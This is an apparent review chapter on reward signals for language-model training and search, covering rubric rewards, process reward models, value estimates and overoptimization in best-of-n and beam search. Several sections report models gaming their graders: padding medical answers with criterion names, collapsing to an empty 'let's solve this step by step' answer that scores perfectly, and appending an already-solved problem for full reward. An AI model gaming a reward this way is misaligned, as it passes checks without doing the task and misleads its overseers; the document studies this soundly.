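No program can test whether medical advice is good, so developers have a language model grade each answer against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. The reward is the share of the total weight given to the criteria the answer meets. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows that this method can fail badly.

Training a 4-billion-parameter model on such a sum raised its rubric coverage on new medical questions from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score for appropriateness, based on doctors' criteria that training had not used, fell from 54.1 to 26.0, and its answers became four times as long. It replied to the message "My baby has a fever" with more than 10,000 characters and met neither of the doctors' two criteria, one of which was not to bury the referral in text.

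The incentive was visible before any training. Adding the name of a relevant item to an answer, without discussing it, raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points.

Gating, the next method tried, sorts the criteria into groups and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. Suppose a group has three criteria and the model meets two of them 20 percent of the time each, independently. Meeting the third then earns on average only 4 percent of the group's weight. ProRubric, the full method, rewrites each group as a single description and adds a condition that cancels the group's credit, such as delaying urgent care.

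| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in gated groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with one group for everything | 36.9 | 33.5 |
| One overall score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Gating the same criteria recovered about a third of the loss, while shortening the answers recovered almost none. Strict gating isn't essential, since one overall score worked as well as ProRubric. Putting all the criteria in one group brought back the all-or-nothing reward problem: in about two thirds of the sampled groups of answers, every answer received the same reward. ProRubric still adds up the scores of its criteria groups, and its answers were still three times as long as the untrained model's. The damage also depends on the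 subject, since training on the weighted sum made answers more appropriate in creative and other writing tasks.

The remaining loss may come from faults that no criterion mentions. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found that 90.2 percent of the weight in their rubrics rewarded an answer for containing something, while only 8.6 percent depended on the answer being correct or leaving something out. Judges who used the rubric preferred the model trained with a strong grader over the untrained model on 85.8 percent of medical prompts, but without the rubric the same judges preferred the untrained model on 78.4 percent.

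A weak grader makes the problem worse. Mahmoud and colleagues measured how often three stronger models all rejected a criterion that the training grader had just begun to credit. With GPT-4o-mini as the medical grader, this rate rose from 39 to 65 percent during training. With a stronger grader, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent. The most common error was accepting an answer that met only one part of a multi-part criterion.

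Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tried to make easy points less dependable by ignoring a random 30 to 50 percent of the criteria at each training step. They scored all answers to the same prompt on the same remaining criteria, so the scores stayed comparable. On science questions, an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 57.4 late in training with half the criteria dropped, compared with 50.4 with the full rubric, as scored by a stronger judge not used in training.

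Both models scored higher earlier in training. The one trained on the full rubric peaked at 67.5 around step 200, so stopping there would have helped more than dropping criteria. The training grader's scores kept rising, so they did not show the peak. The judge whose scores did show it costs twenty times as much to run.

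## Learned estimates of the chance of success

A value estimate predicts how likely an agent is to succeed from where it is now, while tests and rubrics score what it has already produced. The model that makes the prediction learns from examples, which depend on the agent that produced them.

### What the model learns to predict

Let Q^π(s, a) be the chance that an agent with policy π completes the task if it takes action a in state s and then carries on as usual. V^π(s) is the average of Q^π(s, a) over the actions the agent might take there. The *advantage* of an action is its gain over that average:

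A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s)

Suppose an agent under the strict shop rule is equally likely to change the address or the speaker first, and that it completes 80 percent of orders when it starts with the address and none when it starts with the speaker. V is then 0.4, and the advantage is +0.4 for starting with the address and −0.4 for starting with the speaker. Q and the advantage always rank actions within one state the same way, but they can rank actions from different states differently. For example, a pointless look-up on an easy order has a high Q but an advantage of about zero.

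Developers can't look up Q, so they estimate it. In the rollout method, a program returns to the point just after a step and has a language model, the *completer*, try to finish the task several times. The soft label for the step is the share of attempts that succeed. The hard label is 1 if at least one attempt succeeds and 0 otherwise. If two of eight attempts succeed, the soft label is 0.25 and the hard label is 1.

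Rollouts take a lot of compute. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) used about 23,040 GPU hours to label almost a million steps of mathematical reasoning, with eight rollouts per step. Rollouts also require returning to an earlier state. A program can do this for a written solution by feeding the text back to the model, but it can't undo sending an email.

Temporal-difference labels need no extra finishes, because they use the model's own predictions for later steps of the same run. Suppose the model predicts a 0.4 chance of success after one step and 0.5 after the next, and the run succeeds one step later. If each later change counts for 0.95 times as much as the one before it, the new label for the first prediction is

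0.4 + 0.95 × (0.5 − 0.4) + 0.95² × (1 − 0.5) ≈ 0.95

If the run had failed, the label would have been about 0.04. At this setting, the label mostly reflects the outcome of a single run, so the model needs many runs to learn a reliable average.

Developers then train a language model with a numerical output to predict the labels. They use its scores to pick the best of several attempts, to steer a search or to reward an agent in training. These models are often called process reward models, but the name also covers models that score whether a step is correct. The two kinds of score can differ. Xi and colleagues give the example of an agent that clicks the wrong button on a website and immediately goes back, a mistake that hardly changes its chance of success.

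### The score depends on who finishes the task

Suppose an agent has to total a customer's orders from last year. The right first step is to open the shop's report builder, which needs a complicated query. Opening the order list looks more familiar, but the list shows only the latest orders, so it gives the right total for only some customers.

| First step | Weak agent succeeds | Strong agent succeeds |
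|---|---|---|
| Open the report builder (right) | 5% | 90% |
| Open the order list (wrong) | 20% | 30% |

Labels from the weak agent make the order list look four times as good as the report builder. More rollouts don't correct this, since they only bring the labels closer to 0.05 for the report builder and 0.20 for the order list. If each agent is equally likely to take either step, the advantage of opening the report builder is −0.075 for the weak agent and +0.3 for the strong one.

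The weak agent's labels are accurate for its own abilities. If it has to finish the job with its present skills, it should open the order list. The labels become misleading when a developer uses them to guide a stronger agent or to train the weak one. Training on them would steer the weak agent away from the report builder before it had learned to write the query.

Hard labels cause a different problem when the completer is strong. With eight finishes from each step, the right step almost always gets a 1, but the wrong step also gets a 1 in 94 percent of cases. The labels therefore lose most of the difference between the two steps' chances of success, which are 90 and 30 percent.

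Testing the model on new runs by the weak agent would not reveal the wrong ranking, because the test labels would contain the same error. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of research on long agent tasks, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) warn more generally that training and evaluation signals may share the same assumptions about what counts as progress.

*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared rollout labels with human annotations of mathematical solutions and found both kinds of error. On problems the completer rarely solved, the labels tended to place the first error too early, because the completer couldn't reach the right answer even from correct steps. With a more capable completer, the labels tended to place errors too late on problems it usually solved, because it repaired the mistake and still reached the right answer.

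Their repair divides a step's success rate by the completer's success rate on the whole problem and caps the result at 1. They also use only problems the completer solves often enough and soften the labels just before the apparent error. With a 1.5-billion-parameter completer, these changes helped raise the trained model's score for locating errors from 19.9 to 59.1 out of 100.

The division makes labels from different completers more comparable, but it can't correct a wrong ranking. In the example, the weak agent's overall success rate is 12.5 percent, so the corrected labels are 0.4 for the report builder and 1 for the order list. Leaving out problems that the completer rarely solves would avoid this error, but an agent most needs guidance on those problems.

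### Wrong steps that lead to right answers

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained models on labels from rollouts, a language-model judge and people. They tested how well each model found the first error in a solution, and how often it picked a correct answer from eight attempts.

| Source of labels | Training solutions | Finding the first error | Correct answer picked |
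|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Language-model judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The error-finding score combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on correct ones. The model trained on rollouts scored 74.0 on school problems, the best of the three, but only 19.4 on one set of olympiad problems. There it accepted 41.3 percent of the fully correct solutions, compared with 87.3 percent for the model trained on human labels. One would expect this if the completers often failed to finish hard problems from correct steps.

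The order reverses in the last column, though the differences are small. A majority vote among the eight answers did better than all three, at 66.2 percent. Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. A model that doesn't penalize these solutions does well when only the answer counts.

A prediction of success is supposed to tolerate errors that do no lasting harm, which is a fair defence of rollout labels when a user needs only the answer. The defence is weaker when an agent messages the wrong customer before leaving the database in the correct state, because the final check may not cover the message.

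Zhang and colleagues combined the two automatic methods by keeping only solutions for which the judge and the rollouts agreed on the location of the error. The remaining data, about 40 percent of the original, worked about as well as the judge's labels for finding errors. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) instead corrects labels by combining them with the model's own confidence. Noise in rollout labels may grow as completers improve. *Beyond the First Error* points out that models which check and revise their own reasoning make these labels noisier because they recover from more faulty steps.

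### Good predictions, poor rankings

An estimate can be accurate on average and still be useless for choosing the next step. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common training algorithm, uses a second network, the critic, to learn V^π while the agent trains. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) tested the critic of a 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics. They sampled five possible next steps from the same point and estimated the true value of each from 256 rollouts. For most of training, the critic picked the best of the five about as often as random choice would.

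The same critics looked well trained by a standard measure, accounting for 70 to 90 percent of the variation in results. The two findings are compatible because the chance of success varies far more between problems than between neighbouring steps. Suppose half of all problems have a success rate near 0.9 and half near 0.1, and each step moves the chance up or down by 0.05. A critic that only separates the two kinds of problem would account for 98 percent of the variation in these chances without distinguishing good steps from bad ones.

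Kazemnejad and colleagues replaced the critic with nine fresh rollouts from each point. The rollouts identified the best step much more often than the critic did, and training reached PPO's best accuracy in about two thirds of the time PPO took, although each round took longer. The estimates depend on the model that completes the rollouts, but this is not a problem here because that model is the agent being trained, and the estimates are renewed as it improves. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, adds that such estimates are unbiased only for the exact sampling procedure used, because feeding a text back to a model may not restore its original internal state.

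### Promise and progress in AgentPRM

Xi and colleagues trained their model, AgentPRM, to predict both the chance of success after a step, which they call promise, and the change from the previous step, which they call progress. If M is the model's prediction and Q̂ the label, the training loss adds two terms:

½(Mₜ − Q̂ₜ)² + β[(Mₜ − Mₜ₋₁) − (Q̂ₜ − Q̂ₜ₋₁)]²

Suppose the labels for two successive steps are 0.5 and 0.7. Predictions of 0.6 and 0.6 are off by 0.1 at each step, and so are predictions of 0.6 and 0.8, so the promise term penalises both pairs equally. The progress term penalises only the first pair, because it misses the increase of 0.2. When each action has only one possible result, the change in Q from one step to the next equals the advantage of the later step, so the progress term trains the model on advantages.

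Xi and colleagues illustrate progress with an agent that must log in before posting a comment. Opening the login page takes the agent away from the page with the comment box, so a similarity score might fall, but an accurate Q would not fall if the agent knows how to log in and return. The progress term therefore adds no information to a perfect Q, but it makes an imperfect model give more weight to the differences between steps.

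The test of the model used a beam search that kept up to eight partial attempts and tried eight next actions from each. The table shows success rates for agents based on a 3-billion-parameter model, except for BabyAI, where it shows average reward. BabyAI is a grid world with doors and keys, and TextCraft involves making items from Minecraft recipes.

| Method | WebShop | BabyAI | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
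| Training on successful attempts, no search | 48.0 | 64.5 | 36.0 |
| Search with a model of final outcomes | 57.0 | 83.7 | 43.3 |
| Search with a model of promise only | 54.5 | 89.1 | 44.3 |
| Search with AgentPRM | 76.0 | 89.8 | 56.7 |

The gains on WebShop and TextCraft are large, even allowing for the small test sets of about 100 tasks each. On BabyAI, AgentPRM barely beat the promise-only model. With a smaller agent of 0.5 billion parameters, it raised TextCraft success to only 32.9 percent, the same as training on successful attempts without search.

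In the promise-only model, every step's label was the final reward of its run, so the table shows the combined effect of better labels and the progress term. Removing only the progress term also lowered performance. Temporal-difference labels beat rollout labels by 5.5 points on WebShop while using about half as many sampled tokens. But the rollout labels in that test were hard, so the result may not hold for soft ones.

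### Dividing the final reward among the steps

Wang, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *SPA-RL*, avoided step labels altogether. Their estimator gives each step of a run a contribution cₜ, and training adjusts the contributions so that their sum matches the final reward R:

loss = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N − R)²

The estimator learns from ten attempts per task by an agent already trained to imitate experts. The contributions it estimates then serve as rewards in PPO training. The agent also receives a reward of 0.5 for every action the environment can execute.

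The loss constrains only the total of the steps' contributions. In a successful run of four steps, contributions of 0.25 each fit exactly, and so do three zeros followed by a 1, which is the same as the outcome reward. Comparing many runs may narrow the choice, for instance if successful and failed runs share most of their steps, but the loss still doesn't require a contribution to equal the step's effect on the chance of success.

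Wang and colleagues tested this method on 134 unfamiliar household tasks in ALFWorld.

| Training | Tasks completed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of experts | 98 | 73.1% |
| PPO with outcome reward | 99 | 73.9% |
| Best earlier methods | 101 | 75.4% |
| SPA-RL without step contributions | 104 | 77.6% |
| SPA-RL without the reward for executable actions | 104 | 77.6% |
| SPA-RL | 106 | 79.1% |

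The full method completed seven more tasks than PPO but only two more than the version without step contributions, so rewarding executable actions alone accounted for five of the seven. On WebShop and VirtualHome, another household simulator, the full method beat the next-best method by 1.1 and 1.3 points, a difference of two or three tasks.

There is better evidence that the contributions carry some information. Replacing them with random numbers, or with an equal share of the final reward for each step, did about as well as or worse than the outcome reward. Replacing them with rollout estimates also gave a lower success rate than SPA-RL.

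The reward for executable actions has the same weakness as the bicycle's reward for riding towards the goal, because no later penalty cancels it. Without discounting, a success in eight steps earns 1 + 8 × 0.5 = 5, while a failed run of 20 executable steps earns 10. Wang and colleagues' argument that SPA-RL keeps the original training objective covers only the step contributions. Their agents did complete more tasks, so the flaw did not dominate during a single training pass through the tasks, but longer training could make it worse.

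### Reading progress from what training changed

Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, obtain step scores without training an estimator at all. They compare a model that has been through reinforcement learning with its reference, the version from before that training. The score of an action, which they call its *progress advantage*, is

β log(π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s))

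where β is a positive constant. Suppose the reference model changes the address first with probability 0.1 and asks another question first with probability 0.9. After training, the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.6. Changing the address scores β log 4, or about 1.39β, and asking a question scores about −0.41β. The trained model still prefers the question, but the score favours the action that training made more likely.

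The formula comes from a common training objective that maximises reward minus a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the reference. The best policy under this objective satisfies

π(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) × exp((Q(s, a) − V(s)) / β)

Q and V here include future penalties as well as rewards, and V is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dividing these probabilities by π_ref and taking the logarithm gives the advantage, Q − V. This works even when customers and tools respond unpredictably.

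The proof requires a fully optimised policy and its true reference. Oh and colleagues used public models, and they acknowledge that outsiders can hardly test whether such a model is close to optimal. The true reference may also be unavailable, because developers rarely release every intermediate version. The advantage depends on the reward the developers used, so if that reward favoured changing the speaker first, the score would too.

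On four benchmarks, Oh and colleagues had an agent attempt every task eight times and used the score to choose one attempt. The table compares the chosen attempts with a single attempt in which the model always took the most likely next token.

| Benchmark | Gemma4-4B, single | Gemma4-4B, chosen | Qwen3.5-9B, single | Qwen3.5-9B, chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCLv4 (tool calls) | 19.0% | 19.0% | 42.5% | 42.5% |
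| WebShop | 32.0% | 45.0% | 21.0% | 42.0% |
| AgentDojo (office and other tool tasks) | 48.5% | 43.3% | 94.8% | 91.8% |
| τ²-Bench airline tasks | 34.0% | 48.0% | 60.0% | 72.0% |
| Average | 33.4% | 38.8% | 54.6% | 62.1% |

The whole gain comes from WebShop and the airline tasks. On AgentDojo, choosing among eight attempts did worse than making one. On average, the method still beat three general reward models, the best of which reached 33.6 and 54.9 percent. Oh and colleagues chose how to combine the token scores separately for each task, which could inflate the results, but they report that one fixed rule also beat the other methods.

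The score also predicted success better than guessing, which would rank a successful run above a failed one 50 percent of the time. The score did so 72 to 87 percent of the time on the airline tasks, depending on the agent, and 66 to 72 percent of the time on the retail tasks. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the same retail runs, it ranked them correctly 85 to 90 percent of the time for three of the four agents. The progress advantage takes little compute where both versions of a model are available, but a capable judge can be much more accurate.

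Oh and colleagues tested how much the reference matters in a controlled experiment. They trained a small model on the puzzle game Sokoban themselves, so they knew its true reference. With that reference, selecting by score from 128 attempts found a successful one for all 64 puzzles. With an earlier base model as the reference, selecting by score was only 4.1 points better than choosing at random. On FrozenLake, where moves sometimes fail by chance, all the references gave similar modest gains.

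### Fluent steps and empty ones

A process reward model may learn to recognise what good work usually looks like. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Reward Under Attack* by altering mathematical solutions and measuring how two models' scores, which range from 0 to 1, changed. One of them, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, is the model Zhang and colleagues released.

| Alteration | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | Skywork-o1-Open-PRM |
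|---|---|---|
| Reword the solution | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |
| Change the numbers in the question only | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Add an unfounded assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |

Rewording a solution, or making it longer or shorter, barely changed the models' scores. This is an improvement on earlier reward models, which often gave long answers higher scores. The Qwen model's scores changed a lot when numbers were altered. But both models' scores were fairly similar with and without the question, and the Skywork model's scores barely changed when a solution made unfounded assumptions.

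Tiwari and colleagues then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition problems, using a process reward model's score as the only reward. When a smaller Skywork model provided the score, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded about 4 percent. On new problems, the average score rose from 0.246 before training to 0.641 after. When GPT-4o reworded the trained model's solutions without changing the mathematics, the score fell to 0.472. Style therefore accounted for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43 percent. The rest of the gain remained after rewording, but accuracy was too low for it to be evidence of better reasoning.

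This result is consistent with the small effect of rewording in the table. Training had rewarded the model for any wording that raised the score, whereas the solutions in the table did not come from a model trained this way.

When the Qwen model provided the reward, the trained model's entire answer became "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The score reached 1 within 100 training steps, and accuracy fell to zero. The Qwen model checks for faulty steps, and this answer had none because it contained no mathematics. An accurate estimate of its chance of success would have been zero. The Skywork model is supposed to estimate success, but its scores were also wrong.

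The experiment was severe, because the problems were very hard for such a small model and correct answers received no extra reward. Using the score as a potential, with a final value of zero, and rewarding correct answers separately would at least have kept the empty answer from being the best policy.

*EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes scores that rise too high from scores that no longer separate correct from incorrect reasoning. If every score rises by the same amount, the ranking of candidates stays the same, but a fixed pass mark becomes too lenient. If the scores stop reflecting correctness, the ranking fails as well. Across five models and 4,687 reasoning chains, Shihab and colleagues found that the pattern of weaknesses varied by model.

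Steps are also hard to judge when agents use tools. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) compares language models' judgements of agents' steps with human labels. The models tended to approve steps and had trouble telling harmless exploration from errors, but their step scores still helped in choosing among attempts when added to judgements of the final outcome. *ToolPRMBench* (2026) tests the choice between actions more directly, by pairing a correct action with a plausible wrong one from the same point in a task. Larger and more capable models did better, and reinforcement learning looked promising for making the judgements more robust.

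Giving a model a prediction of what an action will do can make it rely less on how the action looks. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) adds a predicted next state to the description of each candidate action on a website. Reward models trained with these predictions picked the preferred action from five candidates more often than models given only the current page and the actions.

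## What search and optimisation do to an imperfect signal

Even if a signal's errors average out to zero, the candidate with the highest score is often one that the signal has overrated.

Suppose an agent is choosing among several possible next steps. One of them leads to success with probability 0.6, and the signal scores it 0.6. The others are decoys with a true chance of 0.1. One time in ten the signal gives a decoy 0.9, and otherwise it gives about 0.01, so a decoy's average score is 0.1, exactly as it should be. The agent takes the step with the top score. With n decoys, the chance that none of them gets 0.9 is 0.9ⁿ, so

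chance of success = 0.6 × 0.9ⁿ + 0.1 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

| Decoys | Average winning score | Actual chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 60% |
| 1 | 0.63 | 55% |
| 5 | 0.72 | 40% |
| 20 | 0.86 | 16% |

Every extra decoy raises the winning score and lowers the success rate. The signal still beats a random choice, which would succeed 18 percent of the time with 5 decoys and 12 percent with 20.

The calculation assumes that the pool has only one good candidate, that the errors are independent, and that an overrated decoy outscores the good step. If the signal gave overrated decoys 0.5 instead of 0.9, they would never win, and the agent would succeed 60 percent of the time with any number of them.

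The agent succeeds much more often when the signal makes fewer errors. If the signal overrates a decoy one time in a hundred, the agent succeeds 51 percent of the time with 20 decoys, but only 17 percent with 200. Scoring each candidate three times and taking the middle score raises success with 20 decoys from 16 to 38 percent, provided the three errors are independent. It doesn't help if the scorer overrates the same decoy every time. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) combines repeated scoring with finer scales and separate criteria, and finds that better verification directly improves the choice among long agent runs.

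Errors can also be shared between decoys. If the signal overrates all the decoys on one task in ten and none on the rest, the agent succeeds 55 percent of the time, however many decoys there are. But sampling more candidates doesn't help on the tasks where the signal overrates the decoys.

An exact check of the outcome makes the most difference. If the agent can test the result, undo a failed attempt and try the next candidate, it succeeds whenever at least one candidate works. With n decoys, the probability of that is 1 − 0.4 × 0.9ⁿ, which is 76 percent with 5 decoys and 95 percent with 20. The signal then affects only how long the agent takes.

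### Choosing among finished attempts

In best-of-n selection, an agent makes n complete attempts and a program keeps the one with the highest score. More attempts usually produce more good candidates but also more decoys. If each attempt has a one-in-six chance of being good and is otherwise a decoy, the success rate in the example is 18 percent with 1 attempt, 31 percent with 6, 18 percent with 21 and 11 percent with 50.

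*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this rise and fall as inevitable for a broad class of selection methods, including best-of-n. The benefit of extra attempts also shrinks quickly. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows that when the quality of attempts is normally distributed, even a perfect scorer gains only about √(2 log N) standard deviations from N attempts. The best of 100 is about 2.5 standard deviations above average, and the best of 1,000 is only about 3.2 above.

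One remedy is to rely less on the single highest score. Soft best-of-N picks a candidate at random, with better odds for higher scores. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested this on models that control robots, where larger pools of candidates increasingly favoured actions with overoptimistic scores. Soft best-of-N helped only modestly, and no single setting was best for both safety and task success under every type of error. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) instead keeps the selection close to what the model would normally produce, because scores are less reliable for unusual outputs. It proves that performance then no longer falls as the number of candidates grows.

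### Selecting at every step

Beam search makes such a selection at every step of a task and can't return to a candidate it has dropped. Suppose that each of ten steps has one right candidate and five decoys, and the program keeps only the top scorer. It keeps the right path with probability 0.59 at each step and 0.005 over all ten. Keeping three candidates instead of one raises these probabilities only to 0.76 and 0.07, because the program must then choose among the next steps from all three, and only one of those 18 candidates is right.

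Monte Carlo tree search can recover from some overestimates because it returns to earlier branches. It repeatedly follows a promising branch, completes the attempt from there, and averages the result into the scores of the steps that led to it. A decoy that first scores 0.9 and then averages 0.1 over nine more visits drops to 0.18. The search also tries some rarely visited branches, which gives underrated steps another chance. Both corrections work only if the scores of finished attempts are more accurate than those of unfinished ones.

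Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, derived a limit on how many candidates a beam search should consider. They assume one correct candidate with a quality advantage Δ over the rest, and normally distributed scoring errors with the same standard deviation σ for all. The highest score among the wrong candidates catches up with the correct candidate's score at roughly

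n = 1 + exp(Δ² / 2σ²)

That is 8 candidates if the advantage is twice the typical error, and 91 if it is three times the typical error. The formula helps estimate how much a better scorer helps, but it doesn't show when search becomes harmful. With equal normal errors, a higher score always makes a candidate more likely to be correct, so choosing the top score can't be worse than choosing at random. Search does worse than random choice only when very high scores are less trustworthy than moderate ones, like the 0.9 that only decoys receive.

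They tested three language models on 5,975 questions from ten subjects, widening the beam from one path to four. When paths were scored by the model's confidence in its own text, accuracy fell from 59.7 to 54.3 percent for Llama and from 42.4 to 38.5 percent for Mistral, and hardly changed for Qwen. When a process reward model scored the paths instead, the wider beam raised accuracy by 6.2 points for Llama, 8.9 for Mistral and 3.4 for Qwen.

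### Guided search against repeated sampling

*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compared beam search with independent attempts that used no scores. Both methods produced the same number of finished solutions, and a method solved a problem if any of its solutions was correct. The table shows beam search's lead in percentage points for one of the models tested, with two kinds of scorer.

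| MATH problems | Scorer | Lead with 1 solution | Lead with 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest level | Predicted success | +11.6 | −3.1 |
| Easiest level | Step correctness | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Hardest level | Predicted success | +7.0 | −23.9 |
| Hardest level | Step correctness | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Hardest level, absent from training | Predicted success | +1.2 | −32.8 |
| Hardest level, absent from training | Step correctness | +5.0 | −39.1 |

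Beam search fell behind even though it generated eight candidates at every step for each path it kept. To find out why, Yu and colleagues completed the partial solutions many times and checked which ones could still lead to the right answer. In 77 to 89 percent of the failed searches guided by predicted success, the program had dropped every workable path at some step.

Counting a problem as solved if any sampled answer is correct favours repeated sampling, because a user with 32 different answers still has to recognise the right one. Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, required a single final answer. Across 23 mathematics benchmarks, choosing from eight attempts the one whose last step scored highest gave 72.7 percent accuracy. Beam search reached 71.9 percent and Monte Carlo tree search 71.2 percent, neither significantly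 worse, but both generated much more text. Greedy best-first search, which always extends the partial solution with the highest score and stops at the first finished one, reached 46.0 percent.

The scorer was less reliable early in a solution. The correlation between its scores and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end but 0.37 ten steps earlier. Best-of-n uses only the late scores, while the greedy search depends on the early ones. Better selection would help best-of-n too, since at least one of the eight attempts was right 79.8 percent of the time.

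Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, used the same process reward model with a smaller language model on five benchmarks in mathematics, science, common sense and logic. In their own method, the language model proposes a step, and a program accepts it with a probability that depends on two scores, one for the step's correctness and one for the chance of eventual success. After five rejections, the program picks one of the five steps at random, favouring those with high scores. The method builds five solutions this way and takes a majority vote.

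| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 47.9% | 587 |
| Majority vote, 25 attempts | 56.2% | 14,778 |
| Vote weighted by scores, 25 attempts | 59.4% | 14,791 |
| Beam search, step correctness | 46.0% | 19,837 |
| Beam search, step correctness, final vote | 57.0% | 19,911 |
| Beam search, predicted success | 58.7% | 12,337 |
| Random acceptance, both scores | 63.1% | 15,179 |

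Beam search on step correctness did worse than a single attempt while generating more than 30 times as much text. The same step scores gave 61.8 percent accuracy with random acceptance, so much of the loss came from always keeping the highest-scoring steps. Some steps, such as an accurate restatement of the problem, also score well without bringing the agent closer to the goal.

On the MATH benchmark, which resembles the scorer's training data, the same beam search scored 77.4 percent, compared with 70.6 percent for a single attempt. On science questions it scored 44.8 percent, compared with 56.0 percent for a single attempt, and its accuracy fell further once the search went beyond about three paths with three candidates each.

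### Why going back helps

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) explains mathematically how small errors can build up when a program only moves forward. In one example, a program writes a string of zeros and ones, and the ideal output has ones in about 73 percent of the places. The scores are correct but arrive one step late, so they never help the program choose the current digit, and a program that only moves forward writes ones half the time. A program that can erase the previous digit can still use the late score to decide whether to keep it.

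Their algorithm, VGB, moves at random among partial answers by either adding a step or erasing the last one. It weights each possible next step by the step's usual probability times its score, and weights erasing by the current partial answer's score. If a decoy scores 0.9 but its possible continuations average 0.1, the odds of erasing are 0.9 to 0.1, so VGB's next move from there is backwards 90 percent of the time. If a partial answer has an accurate score of 0.6 and its continuations also average 0.6, the next move is backwards 50 percent of the time. An overestimate therefore makes VGB more likely to enter a partial answer, but also more likely to back out of it.

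If the program can score finished answers exactly, VGB's output comes as close as desired to the ideal distribution, even though the scores of partial answers remain wrong. But this can take many moves. For answers of H steps, the proven upper bound on the number of moves is proportional to about H³. The bound also grows with the fourth power of the largest error factor, so a ninefold overestimate like the decoy's multiplies it by about 6,600. VGB works only where the agent can undo its steps.

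Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that no efficient algorithm can succeed if all it is guaranteed is a small average error over the model's ordinary outputs. Their guarantee for average errors requires accuracy on the partial answers that good solutions pass through. In experiments with small tasks, such as completing balanced brackets, VGB reproduced the intended mix of answers better than forward-only methods, but usually needed more computation. *Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (2026) extends the idea to generating images and planning movements for several robots. In those tasks, repeated exploration kept improving results with extra computation after one-way guidance had stopped improving them.

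### When the agent itself changes

Selection can return only what the agent already produces. If one in a million of a model's answers is worthless but scores highly, a pool of 20 contains such an answer about once in 50,000 selections. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) expresses this limit as a KL divergence, which measures how far one distribution of outputs is from another. Choosing the highest-scoring of n attempts (best-of-n) moves the output distribution away from the original model's by at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 for a thousand attempts. Training has no such limit, because every reward for the worthless answer makes it more common. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) adds that strong optimisation pushes a model towards outputs that were rare in the scorer's training data, where its scores are least reliable.

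The classic measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to judge every output would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model as the "gold" standard and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then optimised a language model against the imitations and tracked the gold score. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score R followed

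best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. In both cases the gold score rises and then falls. For best-of-n, it peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data on up to 1,000 attempts, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Larger reward models and more training data improved the gold score, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A penalty for moving away from the starting model worked like stopping early and did not improve the best gold score at a given distance. Gao and colleagues also note that independent, normally distributed errors would slow the gold score's rise but could not make it fall, which agrees with the argument about equal errors in beam search.

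*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, and fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to them. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines how the turning point depends on the number of comparisons used to train the reward model.

Training against models that judge individual steps of a solution can fail much faster. In *ScalePRM* (2025), language models trained on the final verdicts of such judges reached the maximum reward within 50 to 100 training steps, while their accuracy on mathematics tests dropped to near zero. With a judge that assessed only the whole solution, training collapsed at about step 400. One way to earn full reward was to attempt the given problem and then append a different problem that was already solved.

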